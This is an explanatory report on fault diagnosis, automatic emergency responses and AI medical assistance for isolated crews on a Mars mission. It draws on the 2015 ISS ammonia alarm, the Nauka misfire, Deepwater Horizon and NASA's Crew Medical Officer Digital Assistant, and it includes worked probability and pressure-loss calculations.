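| Explain the rise in cabin pressure | Controllers |
| Test the air in the American segment | Crew, on Houston's instructions |

The crew and the onboard software got everybody to safety without help, as NASA designs its emergency procedures to allow. Tobias and McMillan explain that the station may be out of contact when an emergency starts, so the crew's first steps can't depend on Mission Control. People on the ground did almost all the diagnosis. Cristoforetti wrote that once the crew was safe it had very little to do except wait.

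With a one-way delay of 22 minutes, Houston's order to leave again would have reached the crew at least 44 minutes after the cabin pressure began to rise. The crew would also have had to choose which equipment to switch off before it overheated. To do all this from behind a closed hatch, they would need to see data from the rest of the ship and send commands to it. Tobias and McMillan say a refuge should ideally have emergency equipment, communications and suitable controls, but on a Mars ship the controls would be essential.

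### How likely a leak is after an alarm

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often leaks happen as well as on how well the detector works. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a leak occurs on 1 day in 10,000, the detector catches 99% of leaks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 in 500 days without a leak. Bayes' theorem, which combines the initial probability with new evidence, gives

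P(leak | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.002) ≈ 4.7%.

After the alarm, the crew looks for other signs of a leak, such as a rise in cabin pressure. Suppose that these signs are missing in 10% of leaks and in 95% of false alarms. Over a million days, the numbers would be:

| | Days with a leak | Days without a leak | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
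| Alarm | 99 | about 2,000 | 4.7% |
| Alarm, other signs missing | 9.9 | about 1,900 | 0.5% |
| Alarm, other signs present | 89.1 | about 100 | 47% |

The bottom row helps explain why the rise in cabin pressure alarmed the controllers in 2015. The result depends heavily on the assumption that such signs seldom accompany false alarms. If the response to an alarm raised the pressure in half of all false alarms, the probability of a leak given a pressure rise would be only about 8% instead of 47%.

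Missing data is also different from a negative reading. If a working sensor shows no change, that is evidence against a leak. If the sensor has failed, the missing reading may be equally likely with or without a leak, and the probability should then stay at 4.7%. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) therefore records missing data, a failed measurement and a negative result separately. Its prototype AI agent works through a version of the 2015 alarm.

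Even when a leak is only 0.5% likely, isolation can be the right choice. If isolation would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

probability of a leak × cost of a missed leak > cost of isolation.

At 0.5%, that is true if a missed leak would be more than about 190 times as bad as an unnecessary isolation. Suppose a real leak would kill all six people if they stayed, and isolation would save them. Staying would then kill an average of 0.03 people per alarm, or one person for every 32 alarms. No space agency would accept that to save a day's work. By this reasoning, Houston's decision to call off the first evacuation after a few minutes looks premature, although it did no harm.

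Isolation is harder to justify when it could endanger the crew. A small ship may have no clean module to retreat to, or isolation may shut down cooling that the crew needs to survive.

Taking a good measurement can help more than thinking further about the alarm. Suppose an air test finds nothing in 1% of leaks and 99% of false alarms. A clean result would reduce the 0.5% chance of a leak to about 1 in 19,000. But that assumes any leaking ammonia has reached the air. Harding notes that ammonia from a slow leak might take up to a day to reach measurable levels, so an early clean result would be weak evidence against one. The normal accumulator level was better evidence.

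### Missing alarms and too many alarms

In 2015 a faulty data unit reported a leak that did not exist. A NASA training exercise in 2013 had tested the opposite case, and NASA (2018) published part of the transcript in a book by its flight directors. In the simulation, a data unit in the American laboratory lost contact with the other computers about an hour before the emergency. The pump kept running, but the accumulator reading disappeared, which disabled the automatic ammonia alarm.

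In a simulation, controllers did not grasp what they had lost when a data unit failed, so the instructors added an ammonia leak. The simulated crew had to smell the ammonia and press the alarm by hand, by which time, NASA says, it may be too late. Controllers tried to split the water loop in two, but the command could not work because the failed unit also controlled the valves. They lost valuable time before venting the ammonia into space, and by then the simulated crew had stopped answering. This was a common-cause failure because a single fault disabled the automatic alarm and blocked part of the response.

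Engineers can make some silent faults visible. Software can show a reading as missing instead of displaying the last good value, and it can list every alarm that depends on a failed unit. A sensor stuck at a normal value is harder to find, because its reading never crosses an alarm limit. A physical model might reveal the fault if it predicts that the temperature will change when the crew switches on more equipment, but the reading stays the same. A second sensor helps only if it doesn't share a data unit or power supply with the first.

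A crew can miss a fault when there are too many alarms, just as it can when there are too few. The station's cooling system needs electrical power and computers to control it, and both need cooling themselves. A fault in one can set off alarms in all three, which is partly why the 2013 cooling failure produced so many. Software can use a map of these connections to find a cause that would explain most of the alarms. If a failed pump explains 29 of 30 alarms, the crew should look closely at the remaining one, because it may indicate a separate fault. Grouping all 30 under "pump failure" would hide that fault.

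The map also has to match the current equipment. Tobias and McMillan describe how astronauts once had to search pages of tables to work out where a failed piece of equipment might be burning. About ten years before their paper, NASA gave the crew an app that made the search faster and less confusing, but the connections it relied on changed fairly regularly as NASA altered the station.

Frequent false alarms create a different problem, because crews may learn to ignore alarms. In the example above, a three-year mission would have about two false ammonia alarms and roughly a 10% chance of a real leak. If a false alarm went off one day in ten, the crew would have about 110 of them, and only 0.1% of alarms would be real. After putting on masks and evacuating dozens of times for nothing, the crew would probably start checking the readings before they moved.

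Tobias and McMillan say NASA trains crews to assume that any unexpected toxic-atmosphere alarm means ammonia, although an ammonia leak is the least likely emergency they prepare for. That is reasonable while such alarms are rare. Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more leaks. A better solution is to add a second detector that measures ammonia in the air directly and doesn't use the same data unit. Its false alarms would seldom coincide with those from the cooling loop. The crew could still retreat when either detector sounded, but they would learn much sooner from the other's reading whether the danger was real.

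### Faults that nobody foresaw

According to the flight directors' book, engineers had not considered the computer failure behind the 2015 alarm to be credible. The software therefore had no rule for it, and a program trained on past faults would have had no example to learn from. The book adds that real failures in space are usually unforeseen or not fully understood at first.

A detection rule can respond to a familiar symptom but may attribute it to the wrong cause, as happened with the ammonia alarm. A physical model or learned detector can show that something has changed without identifying the cause, which is still useful because the crew then knows where to look.

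Choosing among causes is harder. Diagnostic software often ranks a list of possible causes by how well each fits the evidence. If the real cause isn't on the list, the software may still give a high probability to a wrong one, because the probabilities of the listed causes can still add up to 100%. Lopez-Francos and colleagues include a general category, "another thermal-control anomaly", alongside a real leak and a bad reading. This is safer than listing only the leak and the bad reading, but any probability for the general category is partly a guess because it is hard to say what evidence an unknown fault would produce.

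The crew can limit the damage by taking steps that are safe under several explanations. In 2015, staying behind the hatch protected the crew whether the cause was a leak, a computer fault or something else. Resetting the data unit helped to distinguish a leak from a computer fault. But on another system, a reset might stop a pump or erase the record of what went wrong.

### An Antarctic station without a winter crew

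The British Antarctic Survey's Halley station, which stands on a floating ice shelf, has run scientific instruments through the winter with no one there. Live Science's *'Ghost Base' Perched on a Growing Ice Chasm in Antarctica* reports that the survey has closed the station each winter since 2017 because it could not rescue the staff if the ice broke away. The diesel generators could not run unattended for more than a few weeks, so some instruments stayed off during the winters of 2017 and 2018.

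In 2019 engineers installed a micro-turbine, similar to a small jet engine, in a temperature-controlled container, where it was meant to run unattended for nine months. BBGA's *Engineers successfully automate science from remote Antarctic station* reports that the turbine could produce up to 30 kilowatts but initially supplied about 9, and that staff at the survey's headquarters in Cambridge could control it. Engineers in Britain received webcam images and performance data, according to BBC News' *'Jet in a box' powers remote Halley Antarctic base*.

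A fuel spill is an obvious hazard when nobody is there to see it. MercoPress (2022) reported that the survey had fitted better sensors to the fuel tanks to track remote refuelling in winter and help prevent leaks. If the fuel leaving one tank does not match the amount reaching the next, some may have escaped. The same kind of comparison revealed the station's slow ammonia leak.

Halley shows that a fairly simple power system can run for months without anybody on site, but it is weak evidence for leaving diagnosis to onboard software. Engineers in Britain can watch the data and send commands with little delay. The system powers instruments rather than life support, so a shutdown would lose research data without endangering anyone. The British Antarctic Survey (2023) still listed a full standby turbine among its future plans, but a crewed habitat would need a backup from the start.

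Badger and colleagues recommend designing spacecraft so that faults take longer to become critical, for example by making systems simpler and materials more durable. This would give a crew more time to find the cause of a fault, whatever software it had.

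## Automatic response to fire, leaks and toxic air

Good design can slow many faults, but fire, a hole in the hull or poisonous air can still overwhelm a crew before it finds the cause. Badger and colleagues define an emergency on a crewed spacecraft as an immediate threat to the crew's safety, and they sort most emergencies into these three types. They estimate that each can become critical on the International Space Station within seconds of the first sign if nobody acts. Some of the response therefore has to start before anyone understands what is happening.

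### From detection to recovery

On the station, software starts the response and the crew does most of the rest.

| Step | Who acts on the station |
|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors for smoke, pressure and cooling leaks; the crew for chemical spills |
| Safing | Software |
| Warning | Software, or a crew member by hand |
| Moving and counting people | Crew |
| Isolating the source | Crew, with help from software and controllers |
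| Recovery | Crew and controllers |

Smoke doesn't rise in weightlessness, so the station's smoke detectors work only while fans carry air past them. Dust stirred up by the crew can also set them off, so a person still has to confirm that there is smoke or a fire. Badger and colleagues suggest comparing particle and trace gas readings, because smouldering plastic should raise both, while dust should raise only the particle count.

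The software's first safing action is to stop the fans. In weightlessness, hot gas doesn't rise and draw in fresh air behind it, so a flame depends heavily on ventilation for oxygen. Still air also slows the spread of smoke or ammonia. Stopping the fans helps with either a burning cable or a broken cooling pipe and does little harm for a few minutes, so the software can do it before the source is identified.

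Cutting the power is more complicated. The machines most likely to burn are those that draw high currents or have moving parts, and software could switch these off first. But Badger and colleagues warn that designers may leave a machine out of the response because they expect it to be off, and operators may later find that it has to run.

The alarm has to indicate what people should do, even if it can't identify the cause. People need masks for smoke or ammonia, but in an air leak they need to get to the safe side of a hatch. The crew has to account for everyone before closing that hatch. Electronic location tags might speed this up, but someone may have left their tag on a jacket in another module. A roll call can also miss people, because someone who is unconscious can't answer.

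People also close the hatches. To find a leak, they can close one hatch and see which side keeps losing pressure. With four modules in a row, two closures are enough to identify the leaking module. Locating a fire is harder. According to Badger and colleagues, no system in 2018 compared the smoke detectors' signals with the behaviour of individual machines, so a crew might have to switch off a whole area to stop one burning unit.

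Recovery takes longest and depends most on knowing the cause, so outside experts could still help from a great distance. If smoke or a chemical has fouled the air, the filters need enough capacity to clean it and then keep working normally. The crew could instead vent the module to space and refill it, but the escaping air would push the ship like a weak thruster, and the electronics inside may not work in a vacuum. Repairing a hole from inside an airless module requires a hatch wide enough for an astronaut in a spacesuit and an airlock in the right place.

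### How long a leak leaves the crew

Air escapes into a vacuum through a small hole at the speed of sound. The amount leaving each second is proportional to the pressure still in the cabin, so the pressure falls by the same fraction every minute. If the temperature stays constant, the pressure P after a time t is

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−t/τ), with τ = V ÷ (0.579 · C · A · a).

Here P₀ is the starting pressure, V the cabin's volume, A the area of the hole and a the speed of sound in the cabin. The pressure falls to about 37% of its starting value in time τ. The discharge coefficient, C, accounts for the jet narrowing as it leaves a sharp-edged hole. The factor 0.579 accounts for the air becoming thinner and cooler as it speeds up. It equals (2 ÷ (γ + 1)) raised to the power (γ + 1) ÷ (2(γ − 1)), where γ, a property of the gas, is 1.4 for air.

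In a 100-cubic-metre cabin at sea-level pressure, 101.3 kilopascals (kPa), with C = 0.6 and a = 343 metres per second, τ is about 178 minutes for a round hole 1 centimetre across. The pressure falls to 70 kPa, roughly that of the air at an altitude of 3,000 metres, after 178 × ln(101.3 ÷ 70) ≈ 66 minutes. Doubling the hole's diameter quadruples its area, which cuts the time to about 16 minutes.

| Diameter of hole | Initial fall per minute | Time to 70 kPa | Pressure after 44 minutes |
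|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 cm | 0.87 mmHg | 5.4 hours | 96 kPa |
| 1 cm | 4.3 mmHg | 66 minutes | 79 kPa |
| 2 cm | 17 mmHg | 16 minutes | 38 kPa |
| 5 cm | 107 mmHg | 2.6 minutes | Almost none |

The smallest hole in the table would just reach the station's threshold for rapid depressurisation in a cabin of this size. The last column shows the cabin pressure when the first reply could arrive from Earth, assuming Mars is at its farthest and controllers answer instantly. With the 1 cm hole, the crew would have 22 minutes left to act on the advice, but the answer to a follow-up question would arrive too late, at minute 88. With the 2 cm hole, the pressure would have fallen below 70 kPa nearly 28 minutes before the first answer. When that answer arrived, the air would be as thin as at about 7,600 metres, where a person without extra oxygen can think clearly for only a few minutes. The first answer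 would come too late for any hole wider than about 1.2 cm.

Software can use a pressure sensor alone to estimate how much time the crew has, even before anyone finds the hole. It divides the current pressure by the rate of fall to get the leak's time constant, τ. If the cabin is at 760 mmHg and losing 17 mmHg a minute, τ is about 45 minutes and the pressure will reach 70 kPa in about 16. Few other faults allow an estimate of the time remaining before they have been diagnosed.

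The estimate is somewhat too long, because air cools as it expands, which makes the pressure fall faster. If the cabin walls did not warm the air at all, the drop through a 1 cm hole would take 48 minutes instead of 66. In practice the walls would warm it a good deal in that time. The crew could also release stored air to make up the loss, but holding full pressure would use about 40 kilograms an hour with a 1 cm hole and about 160 kilograms an hour with a 2 cm hole.

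### When the right response causes harm

Suppose the 100 cubic metres consist of four equal modules, and the 2 cm hole is in one of them. Five minutes into the leak, the pressure has fallen to about 90 kPa. Closing the hatch to the leaking module saves the air in the other three, but the leaking module then loses pressure four times as fast. Anyone still inside has less than 3 minutes before the pressure reaches 70 kPa, compared with more than 11 if the hatch stays open.

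The hatch soon becomes hard to reopen as well. After about 80 seconds, the pressure on its two sides differs by 10 kPa. This pushes on a hatch 80 cm across with a force of about 5,000 newtons, the weight of half a tonne. Nobody could pull the hatch open by hand against that force. A valve could equalise the pressure, but only by letting good air into the leaking module.

Stopping the fans also lets carbon dioxide build up, though this is a slower danger. A person breathes out roughly a kilogram of the gas a day. If four people shelter in one of the 25-cubic-metre modules and nothing cleans the air, the concentration rises by about 0.37 percentage points an hour. After five and a half hours it would reach 2%, enough to cause headaches, and after about eleven hours it would reach 4%, which is immediately dangerous under American workplace guidance. The isolation after the false ammonia alarm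 of 2015 lasted nearly that long, though in a larger refuge. In still, weightless air, the gas can also collect around a sleeping person's head and reach harmful levels there much sooner.

Restarting the fans would feed any fire that is still smouldering. Smoke detectors need moving air, so with the fans off, a falling smoke reading could mean either that the fire is out or that the smoke no longer reaches the detector. The crew would need another measurement, such as one from a handheld gas monitor, before turning the fans back on.

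Putting out a fire can also create toxic air. An extinguishing system that releases carbon dioxide may be ideal for an empty module but deadly if people are inside. Badger and colleagues therefore say that, while a crew is aboard, engineers must disable or modify any automatic response that could endanger the crew or block its way to a refuge. They recommend turning these responses back on when the crew leaves. This is sensible, but people can forget to change the setting when a crew arrives or leaves.

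### Which actions to approve in advance

Whether software should act without asking depends on whether the crew can reverse the action, how much harm it does if the alarm is false, and how much harm results from waiting for a person to check. The comparison is like the one for isolating a crew after an ammonia alarm, but it counts only the harm done during the wait, because a person can still order the action a few minutes later. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, acting at once is worthwhile when

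p × extra harm from waiting > (1 − p) × harm from a needless activation.

If 5% of alarms are real, automatic activation is justified only if waiting does at least 19 times as much harm in a real emergency as needless activation does in a false alarm. Stopping the fans easily meets that condition, but venting the station's ammonia does not, because it is irreversible.

| Action | Can the crew reverse it? | Harm if needless | Harm from waiting | Approve in advance? |
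|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound the alarm | Yes | Lost sleep; less trust if frequent | People stay in danger | Yes |
| Stop the fans | Yes, if no fire remains | Stale air, warmer equipment | Fire or fumes spread | Yes, with a limit on how long |
| Cut power to an experiment | Usually | Lost data | Fire may grow | Yes |
| Close a hatch | Not for long during a leak | May trap somebody | Cabin loses air | Only with everyone accounted for |
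| Flood a module with carbon dioxide | Not quickly | May suffocate people inside | Fire may grow | Only if the module is empty |
| Vent ammonia into space | No | Lost cooling | Ammonia may reach the cabin | No |

These judgements would change with the habitat. For example, a ship with a spare cooling system could risk venting one sooner. A "Yes" in the second column can also mislead, because reversing an action may take far longer than taking it, as happened with the station's cooling loop after the 2015 alarm.

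The approval has to include its conditions, and something has to check them. On a crewed ship, a rule to close the hatch whenever pressure falls rapidly is dangerous. The rule is much safer if it also requires that everyone has reported from the other side. Conventional software can apply either version in a fraction of a second, and engineers can test it beforehand. An AI agent would add delay and uncertainty to these steps without an obvious benefit.

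### Nauka's thrusters

On 29 July 2021, an automatic system caused an emergency on the International Space Station. NASA (2021) records that Nauka, a new Russian laboratory module, docked at 9:29 a.m. Eastern time, and that controllers noticed its thrusters firing at 12:45 p.m. The firing may have started earlier, since EarthSky's *Nauka module mishap that sent ISS tumbling more severe than reported* says that Zebulon Scoville, the flight director in Houston, got a warning at 12:34 p.m. The warning was only two lines of code, and at first he thought it might be a mistake.

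Nauka's thrusters fired unexpectedly while the module was attached to the station, pushing it as if to pull away. Inquirer's *International Space Station thrown out of control by misfire of Russian module* says automated sensors on the ground detected the drift, and the station lost control of its orientation 15 minutes later. Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021) says the loss of control lasted 47 minutes. *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (2021) reported that NASA first described a tilt of about 45 degrees, but the headline of EarthSky's later account calls the mishap worse than that. The flight director declared a spacecraft emergency, although a NASA spokesman said the crew was never in danger.

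The Russian space agency, Roscosmos, blamed a short-term software failure that led to a direct command to fire the engines. According to Super Punch's *at 12:45 p.m. EDT (1645 GMT), thrusters on Nauka fired* (2021), the station automatically detected the problem and fired the thrusters of another Russian module, Zvezda, to compensate, and a docked cargo ship finished the job. Astronomy gives more credit to controllers in Moscow and Houston. Both accounts could be right, since automatic thrusters may have started a correction that people then completed.

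Counteracting a drift without knowing its cause is usually a good safing response. It worked less well here because the station's thrusters had to push against Nauka's. Shutting off Nauka's thrusters would have dealt with the cause, but the software would have needed to identify them as the source and have permission to stop them.

On a ship at Mars, with a delay of 22 minutes each way, the first sign of the drift would have reached Earth 7 minutes after the ship lost control. A command to stop the thrusters would have arrived no sooner than 44 minutes after the drift began, if the tumbling ship could still receive it, so the crew or the onboard software would have had to stop them.

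Whatever caused the faulty command, a separate safeguard could block any thruster firing by a module that sensors show is docked. Badger and colleagues propose a related rule for restarting failed software, that no program should be able to switch its own power off and on and a higher-level system should do it instead. Similarly, the software that commands a thruster should not be the only check on whether firing is safe.

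### The alarms on Deepwater Horizon

Too little automation was part of the failure on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The rig was about 40 miles off Louisiana when gas from a well exploded on the evening of 20 April 2010, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), gas detectors raised alarms on the bridge, but a person had to sound the general alarm, stop the engines and close the engine rooms' vents.

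The rig's procedure required the officer on watch to sound the general alarm once two or more gas detectors went off. Several went off, but she did not sound the alarm until the explosions came. "It was a lot to take in," she testified. Software could have followed the two-detector rule immediately, and a needless general alarm would have done little harm beyond waking people. It is much less certain that an earlier alarm would have saved lives, because the eleven who died were last seen in or near the drilling area, and the drilling crew already knew it was losing control of the well.

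Accounts of the alarms on the Deepwater Horizon rig conflict. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm was "inhibited" because managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010). The rig's owner, Transocean, replied that the arrangement was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice (Stabroek News, *Key rig alarm disabled before blast*, 2010). The company also released part of an April 2010 inspection report, in which inspectors had found no inhibited gas detectors except those under repair (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*).

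The Coast Guard's account helps separate two claims. The first is that, by design, a person had to sound the general alarm, which Transocean did not deny. The second, that some individual detectors were set to report gas silently, rests on Williams's testimony, and the inspection counts against it. Even if it were true, silent detectors cannot explain the delay, because the officer on the bridge received several alarms.

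Stopping the engines was a harder decision. Gas entering an engine room could explode, and the Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions there. But the engines also powered the thrusters that held the rig above the well. Without them, the rig could have drifted and damaged the pipe connecting it to the well. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* describes the dilemma that a rare, fast emergency may overwhelm the people on watch, but an automatic shutdown may go off when it shouldn't.

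Such a decision can reasonably be left to a person, but that person then needs a rule and practice in using it. The officer had not been trained to shut down the engines in response to gas, or told of a procedure for doing so. The Coast Guard recommended that the international code for drilling rigs specify which shutdowns should follow a gas alarm and which of those should be automatic.

Crews may also disable a safety system that activates needlessly. One control panel near the drill floor was meant to shut off automatically if its enclosure lost the air pressure that kept gas out. Opening the panel's doors could trigger the shutdown, so the crew bypassed it. The chief electrician testified that a colleague had told him the bypass had been in place for five years. A spacecraft crew might likewise disable an automatic hatch that kept closing on people at work.

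The rig's six engines were vulnerable to a common-cause failure. Two were running, and the other four were supposed to start automatically if those failed. Separate rooms protected the engines from a fire in any one room, but the air inlets were close enough together for one gas cloud to reach all six. The explosions cut off the main power, which stopped every fire pump because all the pumps were electric.

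After the explosions, a supervisor tried to disconnect the rig from the well. The control panel appeared to show that the system was working, but he concluded that the signal had never left the panel. A habitat's controls could mislead a crew in the same way if a light came on when software commanded a valve to close, rather than when a sensor detected that it had closed.

The roll call at the lifeboats also failed, because crew members could not get an accurate count in the panic. Both boats left while ten people were still on the rig, and those ten escaped by raft or by jumping. Nobody had a complete count until the survivors were aboard a supply ship more than an hour later. Fire and evacuation drills had taken place at the same time every week, and the drilling crew was usually excused from them. One of the rig's officers said the crew had never combined a drill for losing control of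 the well with one for abandoning the rig.

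## Medical emergencies without a doctor on call

Evacuation saved most of the people on the Deepwater Horizon, and the International Space Station depends on it for serious illness. *Surgery for interplanetary space missions* (Khanna, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the station's approach as "stabilize-and-evacuate", meaning that the crew keeps the patient alive until a capsule can take them back to Earth. A crew on the way to Mars could stabilise a patient but not evacuate them, so it would have to treat them with the knowledge, drugs and equipment it had brought.

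### How the space station treats a sick astronaut

Most astronauts are not doctors, but one in each crew serves as crew medical officer. *Beyond Boundaries* (Jassal, Prysyazhnyuk and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Canadian Space Agency, reports that the officer gets 40 to 70 hours of medical training in the 18 months before launch. That is enough to examine a patient, recognise basic conditions and give drugs. In an emergency, a team on Earth helps with the decisions, and the officer acts as an extension of that team. The written procedures on board are PDF files, which are hard to search under pressure and don't adapt to the patient.

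The medical kit includes an ultrasound machine, oxygen, drips, airway tubes, dental tools, basic surgical instruments, local anaesthetic and a range of drugs. NASA once planned to give its space station an operating table and a full anaesthetic suite. According to Khanna and colleagues, NASA left them out because the crew would always have a vehicle to go home in.

One astronaut's treatment for a blood clot in a neck vein shows how much help the station gets from Earth. Doctors from several specialties on the ground discussed the case. The astronaut took enoxaparin, the one suitable drug on board, until a cargo ship brought apixaban and drugs to reverse the treatment if it caused bleeding. A Mars crew might have enoxaparin, but no cargo ship would bring other drugs, and the crew would wait up to 44 minutes for each reply from the specialists.

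In early 2026 NASA carried out the first reported medical evacuation from the International Space Station. It cancelled a spacewalk, ended the Crew-11 mission early and brought all four crew members home in a SpaceX capsule. NASA did not disclose the medical problem, so outsiders can't judge whether a better-equipped crew could have dealt with it on board.

Isolation matters most when a treatment exists but the patient can't reach it. Khanna and colleagues recall Sergeant Charles Floyd, who died in 1804, probably of appendicitis, about three months into Lewis and Clark's expedition across North America. He was far from any doctor, but no doctor of the time could have saved him. Surgeons now remove an inflamed appendix routinely, so the same death on the way to Mars would be due to isolation.

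### How likely an emergency is, and how long it can wait

Khanna and colleagues cite an estimate, based on emergencies in the general population, that a crew of seven would have one medical emergency every 2.4 years. That is one per 7 × 2.4 = 16.8 person-years. Four people on a three-year mission total 12 person-years, so the expected number of emergencies is 12 ÷ 16.8 = 0.71. Using the Poisson formula, as with urgent anomalies, the chance of at least one is about 51%. Astronauts are healthier than the public because space agencies screen them, but they are also exposed to radiation and weightlessness, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

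NASA requires a physician on missions of more than 210 days, so a Mars crew should have a doctor aboard. But at the same rate, the doctor has about a 16% chance of a medical emergency during the three years, and someone with much less training would then have to take over.

NASA's Integrated Medical Model estimates the probabilities of 100 medical conditions in space. In simulations of four-person Mars missions, the chance of a problem that would justify immediate evacuation from the space station was 29.4% on a standard mission and 6.3% on a faster one. The chance of a death was 1.58% on the standard mission and 0.57% on the faster one. Khanna and colleagues point out that the death figures don't account for the fact that a Mars crew can't be evacuated, and are probably too low. If only a tenth of the evacuation cases on the standard mission ended in a death that evacuation would have prevented,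 the chance of a death would almost triple, to about 4.5%.

The help Earth can give depends on the illness. Someone whose heart stops can suffer brain damage within minutes, which is why every astronaut trains to respond from memory. An inflamed appendix usually takes a day or more to burst, and a day is long enough for about 30 exchanges with doctors on Earth, even when Mars is farthest away. Onboard advice is therefore most useful for problems that develop over minutes or a few hours, for hands-on examinations that need many short questions, and for the two or three weeks when the Sun blocks all contact.

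### How the digital assistant works

NASA and Google are developing the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, a program to give medical advice. Kelly (2025), in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, describes it as a proof of concept, trained on spaceflight literature, for helping a medical officer who can't reach doctors on Earth. Jacobs, in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*, writes that it can process speech, text and images.

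The assistant works through the same stages as a doctor seeing a new patient. In the hypothetical example below, an astronaut has flank pain (pain in the side between the ribs and the hip).

| Stage | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| History | Ask when the pain began, whether it comes in waves, and whether there is fever or blood in the urine | The patient forgets the fever, or nobody asks |
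| Guided examination | Have the officer take a temperature, press on the abdomen and scan the kidney | The officer presses in the wrong place or misreads the scan |
| Suggested diagnosis | Rank a kidney stone above a kidney infection, appendicitis or a strained muscle, and propose a test to separate them | The real cause is not on the list |
| Suggested treatment | Painkillers, fluids and rest, with another scan the next day | The dose is wrong, or the drug is not on board |
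| Human decision | The officer accepts, changes or rejects the plan | The officer knows too little to spot a mistake |

A mistake early in a diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. A kidney stone without an infection is painful but often passes by itself. If a stone blocks an infected kidney, the patient may die unless someone drains the kidney. Fever is one of the main signs that distinguish the two cases, so an assistant that never learned of the fever could recommend rest for a patient who needs an urgent procedure.

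Most of these stages only gather information, but giving a drug changes the patient's condition and uses up stock, so it should count as an operational action. The assistant can only converse with the officer, and a person has to open the medicine cabinet. Conventional software could also check each proposed dose against the patient's weight, allergies and other medicines, using limits that doctors set before launch.

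### What the first test measured

In its first reported test, the assistant scored 74% for flank pain, 80% for ear pain and 88% for an ankle injury. These percentages are marks in a clinical exam that had one simulated case of each complaint. The Jerusalem Post and Jacobs both wrongly described them as diagnostic accuracy, which would mean that the assistant named the right illness in, for example, 74 of every 100 patients with flank pain.

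The scores come from *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System*, a set of slides by Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025). In an OSCE, examiners use a checklist to mark how medical students deal with a simulated patient. Nelson, Garcia and colleagues describe their adaptation of the exam in a 2024 abstract with the same title. A volunteer played the crew medical officer and used the assistant, and physicians compared its recommendations with expert clinicians' decisions.

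In an earlier version of the slides, from February 2025, Nelson and colleagues list six parts of the exam: introduction, history, physical examination, clinical reasoning, treatment and communication. They don't give the weight of each part. If all six counted equally, an assistant could score 83% with no marks for treatment. An assistant could also lose marks for a clumsy introduction and still treat the patient correctly, so the total score can't show whether the patient would have been safe.

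The 2024 abstract reports that the assistant scored higher on diagnosis than on treatment in preliminary results, and that it sometimes disagreed with the experts on complex cases. Weakness in treatment is a problem for an isolated crew, because a correct diagnosis helps little if the treatment is wrong. It would help to know the marks for treatment alone.

Three physicians marked the cases: an anaesthesiologist who works in pain medicine, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, and an internal medicine specialist who is also an astronaut. Nelson and colleagues report correlations between their scores of 0.74, 0.76 and almost 1, and call this strong agreement. But a correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so two raters could have a perfect correlation even if one always gave 20 points less. The slides also don't give the number of scores behind each correlation. If the calculation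 used only the three case totals, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.74, positive or negative, almost half the time.

Kelly wrote that the first trials showed promise for reliable diagnoses. They covered three cases, too few to be the "wide range of medical scenarios" Kelly described. None of the three complaints is usually an immediate threat to life, although flank pain can have a dangerous cause. The flank pain case had the lowest score, and kidney stones, a common cause of flank pain, were among the leading surgical reasons for evacuation in the simulations of faster Mars missions.

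The February slides contain a more encouraging result, in which a small model scored slightly higher than a larger one. The hardware limited the team to fairly small models, so it tested Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Llama scored 78.5% and Gemma scored 75%. The difference could easily be chance in such a small test, but a model small enough for a ship's computer may not have to be much worse than a bigger one. The team also concluded that the "prompt is EVERYthing", referring to the written instructions that tell the model how to behave. If so, changing the prompt could change the quality of care, and engineers should repeat the exam after every revision.

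### The gap between the model's knowledge and the user's decision

In the NASA test, physicians graded the assistant. The randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) instead assessed the decisions of people using an LLM assistant.

In the study, 1,298 members of the public read descriptions of medical problems drawn from ten scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in a control group, any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

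| | Models alone, average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group.

Much of the gap arose in the conversation. A model tested alone received the whole scenario at once, while a person had to work out which details mattered, and many left some out. The models also mixed wrong suggestions with right ones, and users often failed to pick out the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

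A medical officer with at least 40 hours of training and an assistant built to ask questions in a set order would probably do better than these participants, but nobody has measured how much better. A high exam score for the assistant doesn't show how well an officer would do with it, because Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people.

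All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may know more medicine. That would not help much with naming conditions, where the models already scored 94.9% when working alone. Newer models could narrow the gap if they were better at asking for missing details and explaining which of their suggestions mattered most. The 2024 models also had a separate problem with judging urgency, scoring 56.3% for the course of action even with all the facts. An isolated crew can't call an ambulance, but it must similarly decide whether it can wait for doctors on Earth.

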